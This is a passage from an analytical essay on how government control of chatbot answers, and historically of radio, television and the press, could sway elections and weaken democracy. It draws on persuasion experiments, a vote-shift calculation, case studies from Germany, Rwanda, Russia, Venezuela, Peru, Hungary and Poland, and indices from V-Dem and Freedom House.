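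State influence over a chatbot's answers seems to be more persuasive when it is hidden. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less effective at correcting misconceptions about economics among people who thought it was politically biased. A government therefore has a good reason to hide its influence, and a label saying that official pressure shaped an answer should make the slant less persuasive as well as inform the reader.

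Researchers have tested omission less than the other forms. David Rand, a senior researcher on both the Lin study and the 2025 Hackenburg study, warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". But the persuasion results can't be used to estimate how much omission misleads people, because the models in those experiments persuaded by adding claims rather than withholding them.

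Suppose, to use an invented number, that a full answer about a minister's corruption trial would lower a voter's support for him by five points. If the answer leaves out the trial, surveys before and after the conversation would show no change in her support, even though the full answer would have lowered it. To measure this effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a full answer, an answer with one important fact removed, or a refusal, and then ask what they knew, how they would vote and whether they had looked elsewhere for information. Refusals may turn out to be the least harmful because users can at least see that something is missing.

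An answer can also be lopsided without anyone intending it. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. On immigration, the chatbot gave the sitting senator's positions in detail but much less on her challenger, who had less public material on the subject. ChatGPT warned Johnson about the gap. If a government had removed the challenger's material from the web, or required the chatbot's operator to exclude it, the comparison would have looked much the same, and the operator could have removed the warning too.

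### From answers to votes

A simple calculation connects exposure and persuasion to an election result:

votes shifted = *N* × *u* × *q* × *m* × *r*

Here *N* is the number of voters, *u* the share who use chatbots, *q* the share of those users who ask about politics, *m* the share of those whose vote the answers change, and *r* the share of that effect left on polling day. Take a country with 30 million voters and assume that 25% use chatbots, a fifth of them ask about politics, the answers change the votes of 3%, and half the effect lasts:

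30,000,000 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 22,500.

That is 0.075% of the votes. If all 22,500 people switch from the opposition to the government, the gap between the two changes by twice as much, 0.15 percentage points. A shift that size would decide only an extremely close national election. Spread evenly over 600 constituencies, the 22,500 votes come to fewer than 40 in each.

The first two assumptions together mean that 5% of voters ask a chatbot about politics, a little lower than the 8% in Pew Research Center's October survey. Using 8% gives 36,000 votes. Assuming that half the effect lasts is reasonable if people ask in the last weeks of a campaign, but probably too high if they ask earlier.

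The 3% is mostly a guess. It is close to the 2 to 3 points that Lin and colleagues found in the United States, but they measured movement along a 100-point scale, and someone who goes from 20 to 23 still votes the same way. The calculation also assumes that every political answer leans in the same direction, as it might if a government controlled all the main providers. If the government controlled products with half the users, the result would halve.

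Now suppose that 80% of voters use AI and 60% of those ask it about politics, so that 48% of voters get political answers from AI. With the other assumptions unchanged, the shift is 216,000 votes, or 0.72% of the total. The gap between the parties changes by 1.44 points, which would be enough to decide some national elections.

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, doubling any of them doubles the result. The input with the widest plausible range therefore matters most. The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their starting values. It combines *u* and *q* into a single figure for exposure.

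| Input | Low | Start | High | Votes shifted at low value | Votes shifted at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who get political answers from AI | 3.2% | 5% | 48% | 14,400 | 216,000 |
| Share of them whose vote changes | 1% | 3% | 10% | 7,500 | 75,000 |
| Share of the effect left on polling day | 14% | 50% | 100% | 6,300 | 45,000 |

The low figure for exposure is the share of American adults who ask chatbots for voting suggestions. The 14% is what remained after five to ten months in the 2026 experiments, and the 10% is the share who switched in Canada and Poland. The other limits are assumptions.

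Across these ranges, exposure matters most because its high value is 15 times its low value. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues in the 2026 study likewise found that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness. An assessor who can track only one number should track how many people get political answers from AI. The share whose vote changes has a narrower range in the table, but the evidence for it is much weaker because the experiments didn't follow anyone using a secretly slanted chatbot through a real election.

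The estimated shift ranges from about 1,300 votes, with every input at its low value, to 1.44 million, with every input at its high value. That range is too wide for a forecast, but it is possible to set a rough upper limit. If 8% of voters ask chatbots about an election, a tenth of them switch and none of the effect fades, the shift is only 0.8% of the votes. At today's American rate of use, chatbots could tip a close election but not produce a landslide. Search summaries might exceed that limit, because they reach far more people and there is little evidence on how persuasive they are.

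The formula also leaves out votes that people lose without changing their minds. In October 2026, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good asked seven AI products voters' questions. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 5.9% of the answers about how to vote had errors that could mislead someone, such as a registration deadline that was too late. Anthropic, whose Claude did worst on these questions, objected that some safeguards may not have been active because part of the test went through the API. The nonprofit replied that it had compared results with and without the API and found them similar.

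According to Pew, 40% of the 8% who used chatbots for the election asked about registering, polling places or postal voting. In the imaginary country of 30 million, that would be 960,000 people. If each asked one question and met errors at the rate NPR reports, about 57,000 would get an answer that could mislead them. Most would presumably find the right date elsewhere or vote without trouble, and accidental errors hurt both sides. If a government directed such errors at opposition districts, they would mainly hurt one side. The government would not need to persuade anyone, but a wrong polling date is easy to check and therefore risky to plant.

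### The case that the fears are overstated

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They wrote that false stories are already abundant and most people see few of them. They also argued that people who consume a lot of misinformation do so because they want it, so producing more will not attract many new readers. Kapoor and Narayanan reached a similar view in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). In half of the 78 cases, nobody was trying to deceive, and the deceptive material in the other half would have been cheap to make without AI.

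The argument about demand is convincing for fake videos and fringe websites, but weaker for controlled answers. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a decree is lawful wants the truth and thinks she is getting it. A state that controls the answer exploits her demand for accurate information, so it doesn't need an audience that enjoys propaganda.

A better objection is that voters' attention is scarce. Even Hackenburg and colleagues, who found large effects, concede in their 2026 study that its conversations, with a median length of 14 minutes, would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Some voters will put in the time, as Johnson did in his long evening with ChatGPT, but he already used the chatbot for meal planning and job hunting and is unlikely to be typical. A voter who asks one question and skims the reply sees far fewer than 37 claims.

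Laboratory effects should also be smaller outside the laboratory, because participants heard one side and then answered a questionnaire. Vargiu and Nai note that real voters meet many competing messages and can ignore any source they like. Chatbots' tendency to please makes them poor at challenging users, but it also works against a government's slant. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select material that reinforces the way a user already leans. If so, opposition supporters would get some protection from that slant.

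The sceptics are probably right about present-day democracies with a free press and several competing AI companies. Exposure is low, most users have other sources, and the measured effects fade. But their case depends on those conditions, which a government bent on controlling information would try to change.

### When the state controls the default source

In an ordinary campaign, both sides can use persuasive AI, and much of the effect cancels out. If a government shapes the answers of every main provider, the opposition has no chatbot with which to respond. According to the 2026 study, when both sides have equal access to the best models, power may pass to whoever builds them, since the builder can decide which positions a model will argue for. A state that controls the builders would acquire that power. The effect of the slant could also last longer than it did in the experiments, because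 daily users would encounter it repeatedly. It is not yet known whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect.

AI is the main news source for 1% of people, so this reply describes a possible future more than the present. It already applies to some extent in countries where the government dominates the press. The Reuters Institute found that asking a chatbot whether a news source is reliable is one of the more common ways people in Hong Kong and Turkey use AI for news. A foreign chatbot lets these people bypass their own media. If their governments gained control of it, each user would lose a lot, even though there are few users.

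A government may also be able to stay in office against the wishes of most citizens without changing their opinions. It may be enough to stop them from acting together, and a small intervention can sometimes do that. In a model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, each of 100 people joins a crowd once enough others have joined. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99, so all 100 eventually join. If the second person is slightly more cautious and also waits for two others, nobody joins after the first.

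In this example, 99 of the 100 people have the same opinions and courage as before. A chatbot that told one hesitant person that a march was probably illegal, or declined to tell him where it was, could have changed the outcome, yet the vote-shift formula would have shown no effect. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models were especially likely to refuse to help people organise, and such refusals would matter most in a situation like this.

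Real crowds are less fragile than the one in Granovetter's model, because several people usually share each level of caution, and because friends, parties, unions and messaging apps can pass on the time and place of a protest when a chatbot won't. Blocking one channel probably achieves little while the others are intact, but a chatbot that helps people organise could be one of the last channels left once a government has broken up the unions and cut off the messaging apps. Researchers can't ethically suppress a protest as an experiment, so the best evidence on this comes from cases where governments controlled newspapers, radio and television.

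## What past control of the press, radio and television did

Governments usually take over the media when much else is changing too, so comparing a country before and after the takeover is weak evidence of what the takeover did. The better studies compare people who could receive a broadcast with similar people who could not, sometimes only because a hill blocked the signal.

### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

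In the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1918 to 1933, the state controlled radio. From 1929 it broadcast political news that favoured the government, and it kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, which gave his party the same stations for the five weeks before the last election that other parties could contest.

Adena, Enikolopov, Petrova and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used transmitter location, transmitter power and terrain to estimate how well each area could receive radio. While the republic ran the stations, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with radio access. The effect reversed in the March 1933 election. Radio later helped the party recruit members and led more ordinary people to denounce Jews. Anti-Semitic broadcasts worked best where anti-Semitism had a long history and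 backfired where it had been rare.

Radio did not bring down the republic by itself. Even though the Nazis controlled the stations and their opponents were under attack in the streets, they won only 43.9% of the vote in March. By then a decree had suspended freedom of the press and of assembly, and police were arresting Communists. Later that month, with the Communist deputies in prison or in hiding, parliament gave Hitler the power to make laws without it. The case is most useful as a warning about central control, because the republic's politicians built a system for keeping extremists off the air and Hitler gained control of it on the day he took office.

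In Rwanda, allies of the president founded Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a nominally private station that called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority before and during the 1994 genocide. The Journalist's Resource describes it as a key outlet for the Hutu-led government. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated RTLM's effect by comparing villages that could receive the signal with villages where hills blocked it. He measured participation in the violence by the number of people prosecuted for it in each village, according to his 2009 draft.

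He attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10% of the overall violence, to the station. Much of the effect on the militias was indirect, because broadcasts heard in one village also increased militia violence in neighbouring ones. A 2012 draft suggests that the broadcasts may have helped people coordinate as well as persuading them, since each listener knew that others had heard the same call and might act on it.

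Critics object that the study measures where people could receive RTLM, not who listened to it. If few people in the covered villages had radios or tuned in, either the station had an enormous effect on each listener or the result reflects other differences between villages with good and poor reception. For example, hills that block a signal can also slow down a militia. Yanagizawa-Drott adjusts for terrain, but may not have captured every relevant feature. The political scientist Scott Straus, who interviewed convicted perpetrators, concluded in 2007 that the effects of radio were marginal and depended on circumstances, and that face-to-face mobilisation mattered more.

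The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Even on the higher estimate, about nine tenths of the violence would have happened without RTLM. Soldiers, not RTLM, destroyed Rwanda's fragile power-sharing institutions when they murdered the prime minister and other moderate politicians at the start of the genocide.

### One independent channel in Russia and in Venezuela

When Russia elected a parliament in December 1999, NTV, owned by the businessman Vladimir Gusinsky, was the only national television channel independent of the government. Three quarters of the population could receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared election results in areas with and without the signal. After controlling for measurable differences between areas, whether an area had the signal was largely accidental. Access to NTV cut the government party's vote by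 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points, and reduced turnout by 3.8 points.

The 2009 draft of the paper also followed individual voters. People who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition than people who did not watch it but had the same voting intentions a month earlier. The effect was smaller among those who knew more about politics or had other sources of political news, and larger among retired people, who watched far more television.

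These figures describe what a government lost because of an independent channel, so they also suggest what a government could gain by silencing one. Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, took over NTV in 2001. The opposition has not come close to winning a national election since. But the Kremlin also brought regional governors, courts and the registration of candidates under its control, and no study can measure how much television contributed to the opposition's defeats.

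Venezuela's government may have hurt itself by silencing a television channel. RCTV was a popular opposition channel founded in 1953. In May 2007, President Hugo Chávez's administration let its licence expire and gave its frequency to a new public broadcaster. *Static in Venezuela*, an investigation by the Committee to Protect Journalists, called the decision-making arbitrary and opaque. It found that some other stations, whose own licences were up for renewal, had begun to hold back criticism.

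Some parts of the country could still receive a second opposition channel, Globovisión, while the rest had no opposition television left. Knight and Tribin (2022), in *Opposition Media, State Censorship, and Political Accountability*, compared the two groups of areas. Ratings data show that viewers deserted the pro-government replacement and switched to Globovisión where they could. Support for Chávez then fell in areas with Globovisión relative to areas without it. Because the comparison is relative, it can't show whether the closure lost him votes overall, but it is good evidence that closing one channel works badly while another opposition channel is still on the air.

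Chávez narrowly lost a referendum on his constitutional reforms that December. In 2008, Human Rights Watch still found a vibrant public debate in which both sides were equally vocal, but also powerful new incentives for critics to censor themselves. Chávez won a 2009 referendum that abolished term limits. In 2013, buyers with better relations with the government acquired Globovisión. The 2007 failure delayed the loss of opposition television by a few years.

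### What Peru's spy chief paid for television

Peru in the 1990s formally had elections, opposition parties, courts and a free press. Vladimiro Montesinos, the secret-police chief who ran the country on behalf of President Alberto Fujimori, bribed people in all of these institutions. According to McMillan and Zoido, he made those he bribed sign contracts and kept meticulous records. Investigators later obtained the records and could see how much he had paid to control each institution.

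McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, found that a television-channel owner received about 100 times as much in bribes from Montesinos as a judge or a politician. One channel's bribe was five times larger than the bribes to all the opposition politicians combined. Infospigot's blog post *Monetizing Democracy*, which quotes the study at length, adds that one contract gave Montesinos direct editorial control of a station's daily news. Because Montesinos was willing to pay most to disable the news media, McMillan and Zoido conclude that the media were the strongest check on the government.

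The size of the bribes is imperfect evidence of how much each institution mattered. McMillan and Zoido note that a few thousand dollars a month might not have impressed a wealthy television owner, whereas judges received bribes worth one and a half to four times their salaries. Montesinos also needed only a majority in Congress, so if one member asked too much, he could bribe another. But a single television channel that held out could go on informing the whole country, so owners could demand more even if courts and parliament mattered just as much.

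Later events support McMillan and Zoido's conclusion better than the prices do. Montesinos's control of nearly all of television had worked for years, but it failed because of one small cable channel he hadn't bought. In September 2000, that channel, Canal N, showed a video of him handing cash to a congressman. The channels he had paid could not ignore it for long, and Fujimori's government collapsed within about two months.

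### Students in Beijing with an open internet

All these studies look at how people responded to broadcasts that reached them. Chen and Yang studied what happens when people living under censorship can look for information themselves. Between 2015 and 2017 they gave randomly chosen university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet, while others remained under the usual controls. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, gives the number of students as 1,400.

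Chen and Yang (2019) report in *The Impact of Media Censorship* that access alone did not lead the students to seek out politically sensitive information. When the researchers also temporarily encouraged them to read it, many continued after the encouragement ended. Their knowledge, beliefs and plans then changed considerably, and the changes lasted. According to the American Economic Association, the students became more sceptical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy, and more of them planned to leave China. Lantern, which develops tools for getting round censorship, summarises the overall effect as moving the median student from the 47th to the 56th percentile across everything the researchers measured.

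The students passed little of this information on to other people. Chen and Yang used the low demand and modest spread in a simple model, which implied that Chinese censorship could survive even if many citizens got uncensored access. The students were young, educated and living in the capital, so the result may not hold for other citizens. The experiment was also far too small to affect China's institutions.

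### How Fidesz captured Hungary's media

Elected governments usually gain control of the media by slower means than a ban. Hungary is the fullest example, because Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, governed for 16 years, most of them with a two-thirds majority that allowed it to change the constitution.

HotNews.ro's *Căderea lui Viktor Orbán*, a Romanian account based on years of interviews with Hungarian journalists, describes how Fidesz gained control over much of Hungary's media. After taking office in 2010, the government redesigned media regulation and put loyalists in charge of the public broadcasters. In its second term, businessmen close to Fidesz bought existing outlets and founded new ones. Népszabadság, the country's best-known daily, closed, and the popular news site Index came under owners friendly to the government. In 2018 a foundation called KESMA, run by people close to Fidesz,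 brought together 28 companies with about 500 outlets. The government exempted it from competition law by declaring the acquisitions of national strategic importance. In 2021 Klubrádió, a critical radio station, lost its licence.

The system depended on money. The UnPopulist's *Hungary’s Opposition Used Social Media to Topple the Authoritarian-in-Chief* reports that about 80% of traditional media were aligned with Orbán and that those outlets received an estimated 90% of state advertising. An editor at Klubrádió told HotNews.ro that the government owned or controlled 95% of all media. These figures are rough, since one source may be counting outlets and the other audiences, and the editor's station was among the system's victims. Neither figure is much of a guide to YouTube and Facebook, which became important later.

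No single step ended press freedom in Hungary, and most of the steps looked like ordinary business or regulation. An owner sold a loss-making newspaper, a ministry chose where to advertise, and a regulator applied a licensing rule. Hungarians could still read critical journalism online throughout. Anyone judging the steps one at a time would have had trouble saying when the government had captured the press.

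Fidesz won again in 2014, 2018 and 2022. Péter Krekó, head of the research institute Political Capital, told Teczár in *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective* (2026) that more than half of voters in 2022 believed an opposition victory would send Hungarian men to the front in Ukraine. This is strong evidence that false claims had spread, but weaker evidence that they decided the election, because people who already supported Fidesz were presumably more likely to believe them.

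### Why capture failed in April 2026

On 12 April 2026 Fidesz lost to Tisza, a party that Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, had built up in two years. RFE/RL's *Hungarian Opposition Leader Magyar Scores Landslide Win To Oust Orban* (2026) reports that Orbán conceded the same night. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a campaign review by D-Hub, a group that supports opponents of authoritarian leaders, gives later totals of 55.3% of the vote for Tisza and 36.7% for Fidesz. The electoral rules that had given Fidesz large majorities gave Tisza 141 of the 199 seats, or 71%.

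The media had not become fairer. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), from Europe's main intergovernmental election observers, found clear bias towards the government on public television and some private channels. There were almost no debates, and state-owned companies' advertising repeated the ruling party's messages. ODIHR also reported that candidates could campaign freely, turnout reached 79.6%, and almost all the counts it observed were well run.

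People who had studied the system for years disagree about why it failed. Ágnes Urbán, director of the watchdog Mérték Media Monitor, told Teczár that researchers may have somewhat overestimated the effect of propaganda. She was impressed by an argument that economic data predict election results fairly well even when propaganda is left out. She also thinks researchers focused too much on people who believed it and missed how it drove others, especially the young, into politics.

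Krekó still thinks the propaganda worked until a scandal in February 2024, when the news site 444.hu revealed that the president, an Orbán ally, had pardoned a man who had helped cover up child sexual abuse. Fidesz had campaigned for years as the protector of children, and Krekó believes its messages never recovered. Social Europe's *Orbán’s Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story* (2026) reports that the share of Hungarians who perceived a threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026, although the government made the war its main theme. It also argues that the captured media misled Fidesz's own leaders, who could not see how popular Tisza had become.

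The UnPopulist credits the internet. Magyar became famous through an interview on the YouTube channel Partizán that quickly reached a million views in a country of 10 million people. The article's emphasis on the internet may reflect its argument for open platforms and against censorship. However, ODIHR lists television first among Hungarians' sources of political information. *Breaking the Spell* puts more weight on organising and reports that Magyar visited more than 700 towns and villages and that Tisza had over 2,500 local groups.

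One election can't settle which explanation is right, and several may be. The economic explanation doesn't easily explain the timing, since stagnation and corruption weren't new, as Social Europe notes. But prices had risen unusually fast since the previous election, and broadcasters couldn't hide that from people buying groceries. The internet explanation has a similar problem, because Hungarians also had Facebook in 2018 and 2022. The new factors in 2026 were a credible challenger and the independent outlets and local groups through which people could hear about him and help him.

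Fidesz's defeat in 2026 shows that media capture has limits, but it came after 16 years. During those years the government packed the bodies that supervise elections and the media, and from 2022 it ruled under a "state of danger" that let it restrict rights by decree. Nobody knows whether voters with a fairer press would have removed Fidesz in 2014, in 2018 or not before 2026. If they would have done so even one election earlier, capture gave the government four more years to weaken other institutions.

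Repairing Hungary's media has been awkward. Reuters' *Hungary's election winner Magyar says to suspend state media news broadcast* (2026) reported that, the day after the election, Magyar promised to suspend the state broadcaster's news until it could be unbiased. Lercher (2026), in *«Schluss mit Propaganda»*, reports that the new government then ordered state television and radio to stop all news programmes for the time being. There were good reasons for this, but it still meant that a government was stopping the news. Independent outlets, meanwhile, have lost audiences and donors now that there is no Orbán to resist, according to naTemat's Polish report *Obalili Orbána i wpadli w pułapkę. Paradoks wolnych mediów na Węgrzech*.

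### Poland after 2015

The Law and Justice party, which governed Poland from 2015 to 2023, began as Fidesz had. Within months it replaced the managers of public television and radio with its own people. The main evening news became openly partisan. In late 2020 the state oil company Orlen agreed to buy Polska Press, which owned most of Poland's regional daily newspapers.

Law and Justice did not gain control of TVN, Poland's biggest independent broadcaster. In 2021 parliament passed a law that would have forced TVN's American owner to sell control of it. The United States objected, many Poles protested, and President Duda, an ally of the party, vetoed the law. Law and Justice also never had a two-thirds majority, as Fidesz did in Hungary, and large opposition-run cities gave its rivals money and platforms.

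In October 2023 Law and Justice still came first, with about 35% of the vote, but three opposition groups together won a majority. Turnout was a record, above 74%, and would later reach a record in Hungary too. The Polish government had captured much less of the media than the Hungarian one and lost after eight years instead of 16. That fits the idea that the extent of capture matters, though with two countries it could easily be a coincidence.

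In December 2023, Poland's new government used company law to replace the heads of public television, bypassing a media council that the previous government had created. Lawyers disagreed about whether this was legal. *Wspólna sprawa. Po klęsce Viktora Orbána odzyskiwanie mediów na Węgrzech idzie opornie*, an article in the Polish media magazine Press, finds that Hungary's media are recovering almost as slowly as Poland's.

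### When control worked

The best-supported condition for media control to work is a lack of rival sources. NTV mattered least to Russians who had other political news, and Venezuelans switched to Globovisión wherever they could receive it. In Peru, the one outlet Montesinos had not bought was enough to start his fall. A government that controls 90% of the news may therefore get much less than 90% of the benefit of full control, if the remaining outlets are easy to reach and have something important to report.

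The effect of controlled media also depended on the audience's prior sympathies. German radio increased anti-Semitism where anti-Semitism was already established and backfired elsewhere. In Hungary, Social Europe found that the war message still mobilised loyal Fidesz voters when it no longer persuaded anyone else. Controlled media seem better at keeping and mobilising supporters than at converting opponents, and Urbán's point about angry young voters suggests that such media can mobilise opponents too.

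The evidence about courts is weaker because none of these studies isolates their effect. They plausibly matter, though, because weak courts can let a government keep the control it gains over the media. An independent court might have stopped Chávez from singling out RCTV, or blocked KESMA's exemption from competition law. In Peru, Montesinos had bribed the judges who might have heard a complaint about the television contracts.

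Whether the government also controls political organisation may matter more than any of these. The Nazis banned their rivals' meetings and newspapers before they had persuaded a majority, and by July 1933 they had banned every other party. Hungary's government dominated the news but let Magyar hold rallies and Tisza observe the vote count. However, governments that ban opposition parties also do many other things to stay in power, so these cases don't isolate the effect of any one measure.

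### How well the cases carry over to AI

| Case | Nearest equivalent with AI | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| German radio | A new leader takes over rules for chatbots that an earlier government wrote for good reasons | Well, as a warning about inherited controls; badly, as a guide to the size of the effect |
| RTLM | A chatbot encourages violence against a minority | Badly, because private answers do not tell people what their neighbours have heard |
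| Peru | A government pays or threatens the few companies behind the main chatbots | Well for a state that has power over those companies, badly for a small state |
| NTV | A chatbot tells people what state television leaves out | Fairly well, if as many people rely on it |
| RCTV | A government bans one popular chatbot | Well for an open ban, badly for a hidden change in the answers |
| Beijing students | People behind a censored internet get an uncensored chatbot | Partly, because an answer can include facts the user did not look for |
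| Hungary and Poland | A government works through friendly owners, contracts and regulators | Well for the methods, but the main AI companies are foreign to most governments |

Some differences between chatbots and older media could make state control harder to resist. Venezuelans knew that RCTV had gone and looked for a substitute, but a chatbot's users have no reason to look elsewhere if they cannot tell that something has been left out. Hungarians could also recognise government propaganda, which helped Magyar to warn his supporters that smears were coming. A slant that differs from one conversation to the next would be harder to warn people about.

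In other ways, AI is a poorer tool than television. RTLM and German radio reached all their listeners at the same moment, so listeners knew what others had heard. A chatbot can advise millions of people separately, but it can't easily let each of them know that the rest have had the same message, which makes it harder to get them to act together. This limits its use for stirring up a crowd, but much less for keeping people at home, which requires no coordination.

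Most governments would also struggle to do to chatbots what Fidesz did to newspapers. KESMA's outlets were Hungarian companies that depended on Hungarian advertising and licences, whereas ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini belong to American companies for which Hungary is a small market. A government like Hungary's can block a foreign chatbot, as Chávez blocked RCTV, or bargain with its owner over access to the market. The American and Chinese governments have much more direct power over their own countries' companies, so Peru and Hungary are better analogies for them.

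A press captured by the government might still influence a foreign chatbot through its training text. Waight and colleagues found that China's press has done so. Sixteen years of articles from some 500 pro-government outlets may keep influencing chatbots' answers in Hungarian long after the outlets have changed hands.

In the Beijing experiment, access changed little because the students did not go looking for sensitive news. The most hopeful possibility this raises is that a chatbot may supply the encouragement they needed, by mentioning a banned book or a protest when the user has asked about something else. But if low demand protects censorship, a censored chatbot that answers everything else quickly and pleasantly will do nothing to raise that demand.

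The Russian effect of 8.9 points was measured in places where people could receive NTV. If everyone there had watched, and the effect were proportional to the audience, a source that reached 8% of voters, the share of Americans who used chatbots for the 2026 elections, would move the vote by about 0.7 points (8.9 × 0.08). If only half had watched, the effect per viewer would be twice as large and the result about 1.4 points. Both estimates are close to the ceiling of 0.8% of votes that the persuasion experiments suggest. The agreement is partly luck, because voters watched NTV nightly and the government's party was only a few months old, with few settled supporters.

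### The selection problem

These cases don't show how often control of the media damages a democracy, because they are not a random sample. Historians write about German radio because of what the Nazis did. They seldom write books about governments that took over their main broadcaster and still lost the next election.

Suppose that control makes a large difference in a share *b* of all the countries where governments take over the media. Let *f* be the chance that such a case becomes famous, and *g* the chance that a case where control made little difference does. The share of famous cases in which control mattered is then

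*b* × *f* / [*b* × *f* + (1 − *b*) × *g*].

If the true rate is 20%, and 80% of the dramatic cases but only 5% of the dull ones become famous, then 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04), or 80%, of the famous cases are dramatic. A well-read person would think control matters in 80% of countries, when it matters in only 20%. The true rate could be worked out from *f* and *g*, but no one knows those values, so the same famous cases are compatible with almost any value of *b*.

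Researchers add a second kind of selection bias by studying cases where they can measure an effect. Yanagizawa-Drott needed villages without a signal for comparison, and Knight and Tribin needed towns that still had Globovisión. Where a state controls every source everywhere, as in North Korea, researchers have no comparison group. The best estimates therefore come from countries where control was incomplete, and they may be too low for countries where it is total.

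Simple counts of wins and losses after takeovers can also err in either direction, because governments choose when to act. A government that expects to lose has the strongest reason to take over a television channel, and if it then loses, the takeover looks useless even if it saved several percentage points of the vote. A secure government may seize a channel it doesn't need, and the takeover then gets credit for a victory the government would have won anyway.

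The Russian and Venezuelan estimates can still be right for those countries, because each compares places within one country. An assessor should use them to learn how control works and under what conditions, but should look elsewhere for evidence of how often it works. A fair count would have to start from a list of takeovers compiled without knowing how they ended.

Even then the answer would depend on whether we counted elections or countries, and on when we counted. Fidesz won three elections and lost one after it began to capture the media. If we counted countries instead, Hungary would be a single failure, though in 2023 it would have been one of the clearest successes.

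## Measuring damage to democratic institutions

To count media takeovers fairly, researchers need measures of democracy that they apply to every country every year, whether or not anything dramatic happens there. Several organisations publish such measures, and the latest editions all report a decline in press freedom, but none scores government control of AI systems separately.

### From experts' answers to a country's score

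The most detailed measures come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. More than 4,200 scholars and other experts supply its data by answering narrow questions about countries they know well. One question asks whether the government tries, directly or indirectly, to censor print or broadcast media. The five answers range from 0 (censorship is direct and routine) to 4 (the government rarely attempts it).

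Five to ten experts usually answer each V-Dem question for a given country and year, and their answers typically differ from the average by almost a point (Little and Meng, *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*). V-Dem therefore combines their answers using a statistical model instead of a simple average, to allow for some experts being stricter or less reliable than others (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*).

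The model treats a country's true freedom from censorship as a hidden quantity, *z*. The probability that an expert gives answer *k* or a lower one is

P(answer ≤ *k*) = Φ(*t* − *b* × *z*).

Here *t* is the expert's threshold for giving a higher answer than *k*, *b* is her reliability, and Φ converts any number into a probability, with Φ(0) = 0.5. Suppose a country has *z* = 0.8 and two experts both have *b* = 1. The lenient expert's threshold between answers 2 and 3 is 0.5, and the strict one's is 1. The lenient expert then has a 62% chance of answering 3 or higher, and the strict one has a 42% chance, although both are rating the same level of censorship. The model can estimate how strict each expert is because some of them also rate other countries or the same invented examples.

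The model combines all the answers to estimate the most plausible score and a range around it, the credible interval, which is wider when experts disagree more. In an invented example, a country scores 2.9 for 2015 (interval 2.5–3.2) and 2.1 for 2025 (interval 1.7–2.4). *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), V-Dem's yearly summary, counts a country as worse on an indicator like this only if the score has fallen by at least 0.5 points and the two intervals do not overlap. This country's fall of 0.8 points counts, but it would not if greater disagreement had widened the second interval to 1.6–2.6, because the intervals would then overlap.

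By this rule, media censorship worsened in 44 countries between 2015 and 2025, more than any other indicator. Self-censorship by the media worsened in 39. V-Dem separately lists 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic overall, and governments in 32 of those have turned to media censorship.

The censorship score then goes into an index of freedom of expression, which is one of five components of V-Dem's electoral democracy index. The others are clean elections, freedom of association, the right to vote, and elected officials. V-Dem averages the product of the components and their weighted sum, in which expression has a weight of one quarter. If a country scores 1 on the right to vote and elected officials and 0.9 on the other three, a fall in freedom of expression to 0.8 lowers the weighted sum by 0.025 and the product by 0.081, so the index falls by about 0.05. V-Dem puts a country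 on its list only after a fall of more than 0.1. A government can therefore do considerable damage to free expression before its country appears there, and anyone assessing information control should follow the censorship score itself.

V-Dem measures government disinformation at home mainly by asking experts how often officials use social media to spread false or misleading information to their own population. The answers do not count towards its main democracy indices, and experts may not think of chatbots when asked about social media.

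V-Dem recalculates its scores for all years in every edition, so a comparison between two years should take both from the same one.

### Freedom House and Reporters Without Borders

Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy, publishes two indices. For one of them, *Freedom in the World*, analysts agree on scores for 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties. The scores have no uncertainty intervals. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports that conditions worsened in 54 countries and improved in 35. Its *After 20 Years of Global Decline* (2026) reports that media freedom, personal expression and due process suffered most over the two decades.

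The second index, *Freedom on the Net*, uses 21 questions about internet freedom. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) reports that between June 2025 and May 2026 conditions worsened in 16 of 38 countries and improved in eight. The previous edition, *Freedom on the Net 2025* (Freedom House, 2025), found declines in 27 of 72 countries. Freedom House had since paused coverage of 34 countries, so the apparent rise in the share of countries in decline, from 38% to 42%, is based on two different groups.

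Vesteinsson discusses several laws on AI-generated content, including a ban on AI disinformation in the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí. Authorities there used the ban to detain two online journalists who had reported on a video accusing the governor of corruption. His only comment on AI models themselves is that there are concerns they can reinforce censorship by governments such as Russia's and China's.

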